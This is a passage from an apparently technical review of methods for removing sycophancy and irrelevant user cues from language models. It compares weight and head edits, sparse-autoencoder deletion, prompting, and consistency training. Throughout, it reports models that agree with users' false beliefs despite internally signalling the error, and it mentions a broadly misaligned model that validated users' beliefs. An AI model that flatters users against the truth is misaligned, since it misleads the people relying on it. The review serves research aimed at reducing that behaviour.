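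A model that had learned to reject whatever the user believes would also score perfectly. Ruling this out requires testing with users who are right, as in Buchan's two-stance test. Neither of Noël's abstracts reports results for correct agreement or open-ended answers, and a forced choice between the user's error and the truth can't measure either. The rise on neutral inputs adds to the doubt, because if those inputs contain no opinion, the model has no one to defer to, and the direction may push it towards agreement or error in general.

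A dominant direction is also unlikely to serve only one purpose. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted the strongest 1% of directions from matrices in 9 to 12 layers of four models. On five reasoning benchmarks, the models kept between 42% and 89% of their original scores. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, this did more damage than comparable random edits did on average. Their edit was far harsher than compressing one matrix, and Noël reports that his edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning in one small model, Gemma 4 E2B. But he also found that aggressive compression reduces capability, so sycophancy can be reduced without much loss of capability only if the reduction occurs at mild settings.

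Noël's results are compatible with those of Genadi and colleagues, though they seem contradictory, because the edits were different. Changing a weight matrix, as Noël did, affects every token, including those in which the user states an opinion, and the size of the effect depends on the input. Genadi and colleagues added a fixed vector obtained from a probe, and found that steering MLPs this way worked no better than using a random direction.

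### Heads for personas, preferences and errors

Other studies point to attention heads, but they examine different behaviours. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to make Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B adopt or avoid six personas, including sycophantic, evil and humorous ones. At each layer, they measured the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt. The direction of this difference changed abruptly after one attention layer, the 20th in Qwen and the 14th in Llama, and then stayed much the same.

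They scored each head in that layer by how much it contributed to the difference:

contribution = (what the head adds) · (what the whole attention layer adds)

Both terms are differences between the two kinds of prompt. Izawa and colleagues found that three heads stood out in each model, which they call *style modulation heads*. Adding the persona vector through these heads produced the persona with less damage to the text than adding it to the residual stream. Steering MLP outputs had very little effect. The text could also become incoherent while MMLU scores stayed within about 0.5%, so checking an edit only with MMLU could miss serious damage.

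The same three heads mattered for all six personas. This is useful for adjusting a chatbot's manner, but it makes the heads a poor target for deletion, since switching them off to remove sycophancy could also remove humour. The sycophantic persona also comes from a system prompt that asks for it, so these heads may control how a model acts out excessive agreement without causing it to change its answer when a user says that 18 − 12 = 5.

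*Preference heads* concern the user more directly. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, gave models a user's profile and a piece of text that suited that user, such as a headline. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less likely the text became:

score of a head = loss without the head − loss with the head

The heads with the highest scores are the preference heads. The researchers then ran the model with and without these heads and exaggerated the difference:

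new scores = (1 + γ) × scores with the heads − γ × scores without them

A positive γ makes the answer more personal. Setting γ to −1 leaves only the scores without the heads, which would be removal, but the method was used to strengthen personalisation. For that purpose, it did well on news headlines in two of three models, but on scholarly titles it scored below all three rival methods in every model.

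The bigger difficulty for removal is that the sets of heads overlapped little between users, so an engineer could not switch off one fixed set for everybody. Some of the variation may be noise, since each user's scores come only from that user's examples, but the researchers took it seriously enough to select separate heads for clusters of similar users.

Removing heads involved in a behaviour can make that behaviour more common. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a small set of heads that carry a signal that a statement is false, both when the model is judging an isolated claim and when it is facing a user who believes the claim. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely moved, from 69% to 70%. An engineer who switched off these heads because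 they were involved in sycophancy would have removed part of the model's resistance to it.

Even when a head carries the unwanted feature, silencing it also deletes everything else the head carries. Pandey found that agreement with opinions that have no right answer uses the same heads but a perpendicular direction. In Gemma 3 4B, about a third of the 32 heads that best predicted sycophancy were also among the best for predicting truthfulness. An edit along one direction within a head can in principle remove the feature and spare the rest.

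### Why the place with the signal may not be the place to edit

Similar problems arose earlier in research on facts stored in a model's weights. Researchers looked for these facts with *causal tracing*. This method adds noise to the words that name a subject, so that the model no longer outputs the fact, and then restores one internal activation at a time. If restoring the activation at layer 6 brings the fact back, layer 6 looks like a good place to edit it.

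*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing shows which layer to edit. On average, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation in how well an edit succeeded. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2%. Some layers were much better to edit than others, but tracing barely helped to identify them. Tracing results did not predict success any better when five layers were edited instead of one.

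One reason is that an edit can succeed by overriding information without changing the place that stores it. Most of these edits wrote a new fact into the weights, so the result applies more directly to steering, which also overrides information, than to deletion.

Deletion has a problem of its own, which is duplication. Suppose a user writes, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What is 18 − 12?" Two attention heads, A and B, each copy the user's opinion to the final token, and each adds 3 points to the score for "5". The model's own calculation adds 2 points to the score for "6", and the higher score wins:

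| Heads left on | Score for "5" | Score for "6" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| A only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Switching off either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Activation patching suggests that A does matter. If the researcher copies A's output from this run into a run where the user states no opinion, the scores become 3 and 2, and the model answers 5. A is therefore *sufficient* to change the answer but not *necessary*. Both results are correct, but only switching A off tests whether removing it would help.

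The duplication would still show in the scores here, because switching off one head cuts the lead of "5" over "6" from 4 points to 1. But suppose B comes in a later layer and adds its 3 points only when A has not already done so. The lead is then 1 point with both heads on and 1 point with either alone, so testing heads one at a time will not detect either of them. Testing pairs would, but Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which make 523,776 pairs.

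Real models do partly compensate in this way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot, leaving the effect stronger than before the deletion.

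They identify two mechanisms that partly make up for a removed head without needing a spare one. The first is normalisation. Before producing its output, a model rescales the residual stream to a roughly fixed length. Suppose the stream has 6 units along the direction that favours "5", half of them from head A, and 8 units in other directions. Its length is 10, so the share along the direction is 6/10 = 0.6. Without A, the stream has 3 units along the direction and a length of about 8.5, so the share is about 0.35. If the model still divided by 10, the share would be 0.3, so rescaling by the new length undoes about a sixth of the loss. The second mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. They cancel less when the head is gone, which offsets some of the loss.

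These studies did not look at cues about the user. Jain and colleagues come closest. They found that no single head was necessary for the sycophantic modes they studied, which they link to self-repair. This compensation by other heads adds to the problem of re-entry from earlier tokens. It is also a reason to delete heads in groups, and Pandey's large effect came from silencing a set of heads.

### What would reconcile the findings

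The studies of sycophancy disagree about location partly because they examine different behaviours:

| Study | Behaviour | Proposed location | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | Abandoning a correct answer after a challenge | Some heads, mainly in middle layers | Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B |
| Noël | Picking the user's wrong option | One MLP matrix | 10 of 11 models, 1 to 14 billion parameters |
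| Izawa and colleagues | Acting out a sycophantic persona | Three heads in one layer | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Pandey | Agreeing with a false belief | A small set of heads that signal errors | 12 models, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |

Two studies of the same behaviour need to use the same prompts for their results to be comparable. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, without changing the wording, and sycophancy rose in all five models tested. A claim at the end of the prompt is closer to the answer, and its effect may depend on different attention heads, so two studies could disagree just because their prompts put the same sentences in a different order.

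A fair comparison would use one model and one set of questions, with users who are right, users who are wrong and users who give no opinion. Researchers would compress Noël's matrix in one run, edit the selected heads in another, and do both in a third, with random edits of equal size as controls.

The combined run would be the most informative. The matrix and the heads may be steps in one process. For example, the heads may carry the opinion to the final token, and the matrix may turn it into a preference for an answer. Either edit alone would then remove most of the opinion's influence, and adding the other would do little more. In that case, Noël and Genadi and colleagues could both be right about where an edit works, and would be wrong only if they claimed that theirs was the only place. If the matrix and the heads are instead separate routes to the answer, as A and B are, each edit alone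 would do little and the two together would do much more.

Besides comparing the answers, researchers would need to train new probes after each edit, at the last token before the model starts its reply. If the model stops deferring but a probe can still detect the user's opinion in the last layers, the edit has blocked one use of the opinion and left it available for others. It would then be important to test the model on open-ended questions too, because a model that no longer picks the user's option from a list may still argue for it in a paragraph.

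## Sparse autoencoders as removal tools

Nearly every edit described so far needed labelled examples of a feature that researchers had chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled text. Researchers then search the dictionary for entries that should not affect the answer and delete them.

### How an entry is deleted

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation x into a long list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry, most of which are zero:

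fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

The *decoder* rebuilds the activation as a sum of the entries' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + b

Training adjusts both parts to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few entries, and λ sets how much this matters. (The formula assumes that every direction has length one.)

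In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. About 65% of the entries in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they did not activate on any of 10 million sample tokens.

A small example shows how deletion works. Let activations have three numbers, and let the dictionary have two entries, "child" with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "subtraction" with direction (1, 0, 0). A child's question about 18 − 12 gives the activation (4.2, 1.6, 0.5), and the encoder computes

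- child: max(0, 1.25 × 1.6) = 2
- subtraction: max(0, 4.2 − 0.75 × 1.6) = 3

To delete "child", the engineer sets its strength to zero. This subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activation and leaves (3, 0, 0.5), with "subtraction" still at its full strength of 3. Plain projection would have weakened "subtraction" and left (1.92, −1.44, 0.5).

While the "child" entry is active, this edit is the same as the oblique projection described earlier, including its drawback of stretching other parts of the activation. Unlike the projection, it does nothing when the entry is inactive, so an adult's question would pass through unchanged.

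### What deletion can leave behind

The decoder in the example rebuilds (4.2, 1.6, 0) and misses the final 0.5. This *reconstruction error* can contain information about the unwanted feature that remains after the edit. If an adult's activation for the same question is (3, 0, 0.1), later layers can still use the last number to tell the child's edited activation from the adult's.

The engineer could discard the error and pass on only the edited reconstruction, but the model needs some of what the error contains. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activations, yet removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Researchers therefore often add the error back after the edit, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming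 Training* (2026) does, so that only the chosen entries change.

The evidence is mixed on how much information survives removal in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) traced how a classifier sorts biographies by profession and found error terms among the components that influenced its output, though those terms may not have carried information about gender. But Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia's ability to match verbs to their subjects by deleting a few components, even with all the errors left in place.

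A dictionary can also split one concept across several entries. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this with the first letters of words. A probe that could use two entries recognised words beginning with L much better than a probe that could use only one, but the second entry made little difference for N. Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts more finely. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that a single entry for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary became eleven in the largest. An engineer who wants to delete "child" may have to find separate entries for toddlers, pupils and teenagers, and any entry they miss still carries the user's age.

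*Absorption* is harder to notice. It happens when a specific concept nearly always implies a general one, as "recess" implies "child". Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions c and r, and the word "recess" gives the activation c + r. The SAE can describe this in two ways:

| Entries used | Strengths | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "child" and "recess" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One entry along c + r | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

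A sparse autoencoder can represent a message about recess with separate "recess" and "child" entries, or with a single "recess" entry that includes childhood. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but training favours the second because it uses fewer active entries. The "child" entry then stays inactive whenever "recess" is active, so deleting it has no effect on a message about recess, even though it looks like a general detector of children. Deleting the "recess" entry would remove the information about the child, but also the topic.

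*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how an entry for words starting with S might respond to 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason. According to *A is for Absorption*, wider and sparser dictionaries have higher rates of absorption. Training a bigger SAE of the same kind therefore doesn't avoid the problem, although Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption in *Matryoshka* SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

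### Entries that do not match their labels

People can't label millions of entries by hand, so a second language model usually does it by describing what the texts that activate each entry have in common. Ronge and colleagues tested such labels on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 entries for each of its 32 layers.

Some entries worked as advertised. One with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Others were misleading:

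| Label | What the entry responded to |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Also the exposure setting on a camera |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | Over 96% of all tokens |

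When Ronge and colleagues strongly suppressed the first of these features and prompted the model with a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Someone trying to remove the concept of coffee would not have expected this change or had any reason to test for it.

Similar labels also did little to distinguish entries. Five entries in layer 18 concerned coffee, and the researchers picked ten words or phrases to suit each one. The matching entry responded most strongly to its own words in only two of the five cases.

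Steering was erratic too. Strengthening an entry for tennis by 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at 2. An entry about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5, hot tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8.

Ronge and colleagues looked for telling examples rather than taking a random sample, so their results don't show what share of labels is wrong. Their suppression experiments used strengths such as −2, −10 and −20, which push against an entry rather than just setting it to zero. The mismatched labels are the more important finding for removal, because anyone who selects entries by label relies on the labels being accurate.

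### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence for SAEs as removal tools. Their method, SHIFT, uses human judgement to remove a feature that the training data cannot separate from the task.

A linear classifier was trained on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, it identified profession with only 61.9% accuracy, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

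LEACE could not have fixed this with the same training data, because gender and profession have identical labels there and erasing one erases the other. SHIFT gets around the problem in three steps:

1. Find the dictionary entries that most affect the classifier's predictions.
2. Have a person inspect each entry and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant entries to zero.

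Deleting every entry in turn would make the first step slow, so Marks and colleagues used *attribution*, which estimates the effect of each deletion from a slope. Suppose an entry has strength 4, and the classifier's loss falls by 0.1 for each extra unit of strength. Deleting the entry should then raise the loss by about 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The slope can change as the strength falls, so they averaged it over ten points between the current strength and zero.

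This left 67 entries from SAEs throughout the model. After looking at the texts that activated each entry and the words it made more likely, they judged 55 to be irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. These are the results on the balanced test set:

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
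| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons deleted using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 entries deleted using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Selecting entries by human judgement worked as well as selecting them with the help of gender labels, and better for the group with the worst results of the four. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

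The retraining step works as a mild recovery test. It used the original biographies, in which gender still predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could have relied on gender again. Instead, its agreement with gender fell further. This doesn't show that gender was no longer decodable, because the classifier could get every training label right from profession alone. A new probe trained on gender labels would be a stricter test.

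The task may also have been too easy. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that SAEs are not needed to remove the bias in this dataset. Gender in a biography is often visible in single words such as "she" and "her", and deleting entries that respond to those words may do little more than deleting the words would. The post concludes that this dataset is too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A user's age would be much harder to remove if it showed only in what they asked about.

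### Benchmarks based on SHIFT

Inspecting entries by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model, and found that scores with and without its judgements correlated closely (r = 0.81). *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues ran on more than 200 SAEs, leaves out the judge altogether. Its test of *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) selects entries with a probe trained on the unwanted feature, such as gender, and deletes a fixed number of them. The score is

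SCR = (accuracy after deletion − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

A score of 1 means that the deletion restored all the accuracy lost to the bias. For the results above, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Because the benchmark relies on labels for the unwanted feature, it tests only whether the dictionary separates gender from profession, not whether a person could have spotted gender without labels.

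Scores on larger models are much lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested a public SAE with about 65,000 entries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Deleting 10 entries gave an average score of 0.17, and deleting 500 gave 0.35. Some of the gap from 0.86 must come from differences in the set-up, since SHIFT deleted entries throughout a smaller model and *SAEBench* edits one layer. But the score keeps rising up to 500 entries, which is also what we would expect from splitting.

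Chanin's main conclusion is that researchers should stop using SCR to compare SAEs. If SCR worked, an SAE's score should rise during training, but with 500 deletions the scores fell. With 10 deletions, they fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison.

A further check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that each of 35 SAEs could be measured on how well it had recovered them. The correlation between recovery and the SCR score was 0.65 with 10 deletions, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deletions, a perfect dictionary made from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the trained SAEs.

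This odd result has a plausible explanation. A perfect dictionary needs only one entry for the unwanted feature, so a test that always deletes ten entries can also delete up to nine harmless ones. A worse dictionary that splits the feature across ten entries would lose fewer harmless ones. An engineer who deletes a fixed number of entries would have the same problem.

The audit weakens Karvonen and colleagues' finding that Matryoshka SAEs are best at removing spurious correlations. It doesn't undermine the original SHIFT result, which is based on the classifier's accuracy, not on a ranking of SAEs.

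### From a classifier to a model's answers

SHIFT changed a classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Changing the language model's own output is closer to the problem of extraneous features, but results have been less consistent.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) deleted SAE entries in Gemma 2 9B to reduce stereotypes that link race and gender to professions. Selecting the entries by attribution reduced both stereotypes, and the model recognised the demographic associations of names as well as before, so it kept this knowledge but applied it less where it wasn't wanted. For stereotypes about education, the same method increased bias overall, and selecting entries by correlation worked better. An engineer would therefore need to test each selection method for every attribute.

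The best-known criticism of SAEs comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering. According to Chanin's summary, steering with SAE entries worked less well than either prompting or steering with the difference between two group averages. But the benchmark mainly tests whether a method can bring a concept into an answer, and an SAE that does this poorly might still be useful for deleting a concept.

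Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights, when they used labelled data to select and label the SAE entries. Poor entry selection may therefore explain much of the earlier result. But an engineer with enough labelled data to choose the right entry could also compute a direction from group averages, so needing that data removes part of the SAE's advantage.

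### Finding entries by their effect

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, report how OpenAI searches for such entries in its own models. One of their experiments concerned a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 148 pairs of replies, each with one undesirable and one appropriate reply to the same prompt, and scored the SAE entries by attribution:

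score = −(slope of the loss) × (amount present − average amount)

Unlike the version in SHIFT, this score compares the amount of each entry present with its average rather than with zero. If the loss falls by 0.1 per unit, as before, and the amount present is 4 against an average of 3, the score is only 0.1. An entry scores highly if it makes the reply more likely and is unusually active in the prompt. For each entry, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted the score for the appropriate reply from the score for the undesirable one, averaged the differences over the pairs, and kept the top 100 entries.

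They then steered with each of these entries. More of them changed the behaviour than of the 100 entries chosen because their activations differed most between this model and a better-behaved one, and the average change was larger. An entry's activity is thus a weaker guide to what it does than its estimated effect on the output. Labels based on the texts that activate an entry have the same weakness.

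The top entry also ranked first in another experiment, on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. It responds to heated political writing, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it increased undesirable validation by 40% and misaligned behaviour by 53%, but these figures don't show how much deleting it would reduce either behaviour. Deleting it might also make the model worse at helping someone write a rousing speech.

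The report also gives no results on whether the steered model still agreed with users who were right, whether its general ability suffered, or whether a new probe could recover the suppressed feature. The attribution score ignores the encoder and uses everything along an entry's direction, so overlapping features can contribute to it, as they do in plain projection. OpenAI does not name the models, which makes the experiments hard to repeat outside the company.

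### Training entries to overlap less

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to reduce the overlap itself. They add a term to the SAE's training loss that grows with the squared dot product of every pair of directions:

overlap penalty = γ × sum of (dᵢ·dⱼ)² over all pairs

This can't make the directions exactly perpendicular, because their SAE has 65,536 entries and Gemma 2 2B's activations have only 2,304 dimensions. It can come close, though. The Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, implies that the typical (root mean square) overlap could be as low as 0.02, compared with 0.6 in the example of "child" and "subtraction". The penalty might also discourage absorption, since an entry that combines "recess" and "child" has an overlap of 0.71 with "child".

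Miller and colleagues trained an SAE with this penalty on activations from maths problems and inserted it halfway through Gemma. They froze the decoder and lightly retrained the model around it. The model receives only the SAE's reconstruction, so a feature cannot bypass the edit through an error term.

To test the result, they switched off the entry for a man's first name in a word problem and inserted the entry for another name. Twelve names and 30 problems gave 3,960 swaps. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without the penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. In one case, they replaced "Mike" with an entry for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman but still calculated the correct number of pages in his letters.

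The evidence that the edits disturbed less of the rest of the answer is weaker. The share of the original answer's words that reappeared in the same order after the swap rose from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.773 with the strongest one, but the two milder penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. If less overlap steadily reduced side effects, the milder penalties should have raised this share a little too.

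A name also has no effect on the answer to a sum, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment therefore shows that they can replace an irrelevant detail without harming the arithmetic, but not that they can stop a detail from changing the model's answer. A fairer test for extraneous features would start with a problem that the model gets wrong because of the user's stated opinion, delete the opinion's entries, and check whether the answer becomes correct. It would also have to compare the result with the original Gemma, because this method retrains the model before deleting any entries, and retraining alone could change how much the model defers to users.

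## How internal removal compares with prompting and retraining

Editing a model's activations is worthwhile only if it works better than changing the prompt or retraining the model. Few experiments compare these methods directly, and their results are mixed. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steering selected heads worked better than telling the model to stay truthful. On *AxBench*, prompting worked better than steering with SAE entries. In Yan and colleagues' film conversations, neither the edit nor an instruction to ignore demographics was reliable.

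### Changing the prompt

*Redaction* deletes the cue before the model reads the prompt. If it also removes everything that hints at the cue, later layers cannot recover it. This worked well for the stated identities that Zhang and colleagues tested, but some cues, like the playground games, are part of the request, so deleting them would change what is being asked.

An instruction to ignore the cue is easy to write, but it leaves the cue in the prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions under such instructions with their decisions when the information was missing from the prompt. Telling a model to ignore the information, or to imagine not knowing it, did not bring its decisions closer to those it made without the information, and sometimes moved them further away. To follow the instruction,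 the model has to estimate what it would have decided without the cue, and it may overcorrect.

Showing the model its own blind answer worked much better. In the example of the sum, the model would first answer only "What is 18 − 12?", then receive the user's full message along with its earlier answer, 6. This made decisions fairer and sharply reduced sycophancy, although some models occasionally overrode their blind answer in the user's favour. The method needs an extra run of the model, and because it also needs a redacted prompt, it has the same difficulty with cues that are hard to redact.

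Asking the model for an independent opinion can also reduce sycophancy, but the size of the effect depends on the questions. In *SyPS* (2026), such a request lowered the sycophancy score by 0.196 on one dataset but by only 0.042 on another, which uses posts from people asking whether they behaved badly. Paraphrases of the request had similar effects (0.182 and 0.029), so the wording probably doesn't explain the difference between the datasets.

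A prompt can also ask the model to weigh the user's opinion instead of ignoring it. Shapira and colleagues used a baseline prompt that tells the model to treat the user's claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree". Weighing the opinion is a better goal than ignoring it when the user may know something the model does not.

### Training on opinions unrelated to the truth

Retraining changes the model's weights, so nobody has to edit each prompt or activation afterwards. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), an early example, Wei, Huang and colleagues turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, regardless of whether it was true, and trained the model to give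 the correct answer.

The model can learn this lesson only if it can already classify the claim correctly as true or false. Otherwise, it can't distinguish the correct answers from random ones. Wei and colleagues therefore removed the user's opinion from each example, tested the model on the bare claim, and discarded the examples it got wrong.

Retraining four versions of Flan-PaLM, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, made them repeat the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. On 2,500 false sums that the user endorsed, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, the three larger models went from mostly agreeing with the user to almost always disagreeing, but the smallest began to agree with every false sum.

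Every sum in the test was false, so the results could reflect either less deference or a habit of rejecting every claim. Such a habit is less likely because the training data include users who are right.

### Consistency training on answers

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would without the cue. The first version for this purpose, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It has three steps:

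1. Give the model the plain prompt and save its reply.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5."
3. Train the model to give the saved reply to the prompt with the cue.

If y₁, y₂, ... are the tokens of the saved reply, the loss is

BCT loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | prompt with cue, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the saved reply is "6", and the cue has lowered the model's probability of saying "6" to 0.2. The loss is then −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Unlike Wei and colleagues' method, BCT doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. But if the model's saved reply is wrong, BCT trains the model to repeat the error.

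Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it. Training reduced this gap from 23 percentage points to 3, a drop of 86%. However, training the model on its own replies with no cue in the prompt lowered the gap to 16 points, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on the cue.

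The training also reduced the effect of eight biases it had not included, from 43 points to 27 on average, compared with 38 for the control. It helped little when the prompt contained a whole argument for a wrong answer (67 to 59). Accuracy on plain questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control's accuracy fell just as much. More worryingly, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, which suggests that the model had learned to ignore some things it should have used.

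### Consistency training on activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a version that trains on activations, *activation consistency training* (ACT). Its loss is

ACT loss = average over t and l of ‖h(t, l, with cue) − h₀(t, l, plain)‖²

Here h is the residual-stream activation of the model being trained at token t and layer l, and h₀ is the original model's fixed activation for the plain prompt. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. For "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What is 18 − 12?", those are the tokens of the question. Training on all token positions made the model's behaviour unstable.

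The ACT loss doesn't require the engineer to find a direction, because the difference between the two activations contains whatever the cue changed. Suppose a cue shifts the activation by (3, 0) in one conversation and by (0, 3) in another. The average direction is (0.71, 0.71), and projecting it out leaves a shift of length 2.1 in each conversation, 71% of the original. The ACT loss penalises both shifts in full. This could be an advantage for cues like those in the film conversations, whose effects varied greatly between scenarios. The engineer also doesn't have to choose a layer or head, but must know the cue well enough to write matching prompts with and without it.

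Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea in Gemma 2 2B by patching activations from the plain prompt into a prompt where the user suggests a wrong answer. The share of answers that avoided the user's suggestion rose from 49% to 86% when they patched every layer, but only to 65% when they patched layer 20 alone.

The 86% is about as high as this score can go. The model gets 39% of the plain questions wrong, and if the suggested option is a random one of the three wrong ones, it will choose that option by chance about 13% of the time. Even a model that completely ignored the user would therefore score about 87%. Patching isn't a practical remedy, since anyone who has the plain prompt can simply use it, but it gives a standard for judging the trained models:

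| Model | Avoids user's wrong option: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

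By the same estimate, both methods closed between a third and a little over half of the gap in the Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B, they did about as well as patching one layer. In Gemini, the strongest model Irpan and colleagues tested, ACT improved resistance by only 0.7 points and lowered the MMLU score by 2.5, while BCT improved resistance by 3.2 points and lowered the MMLU score by 1.2. Their conclusion that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy equally well therefore doesn't hold for Gemini.

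The saved replies need to come from the model itself. Gemini's MMLU score fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why a low loss does not show erasure

If the ACT loss reached exactly zero, the question's tokens would contain no information about the cue. In practice, training only reduces the loss, so a probe may still detect a small difference, as with the soft filters. The loss also doesn't cover the cue's own tokens or the reply, so attention heads can still copy the opinion from the cue to the reply.

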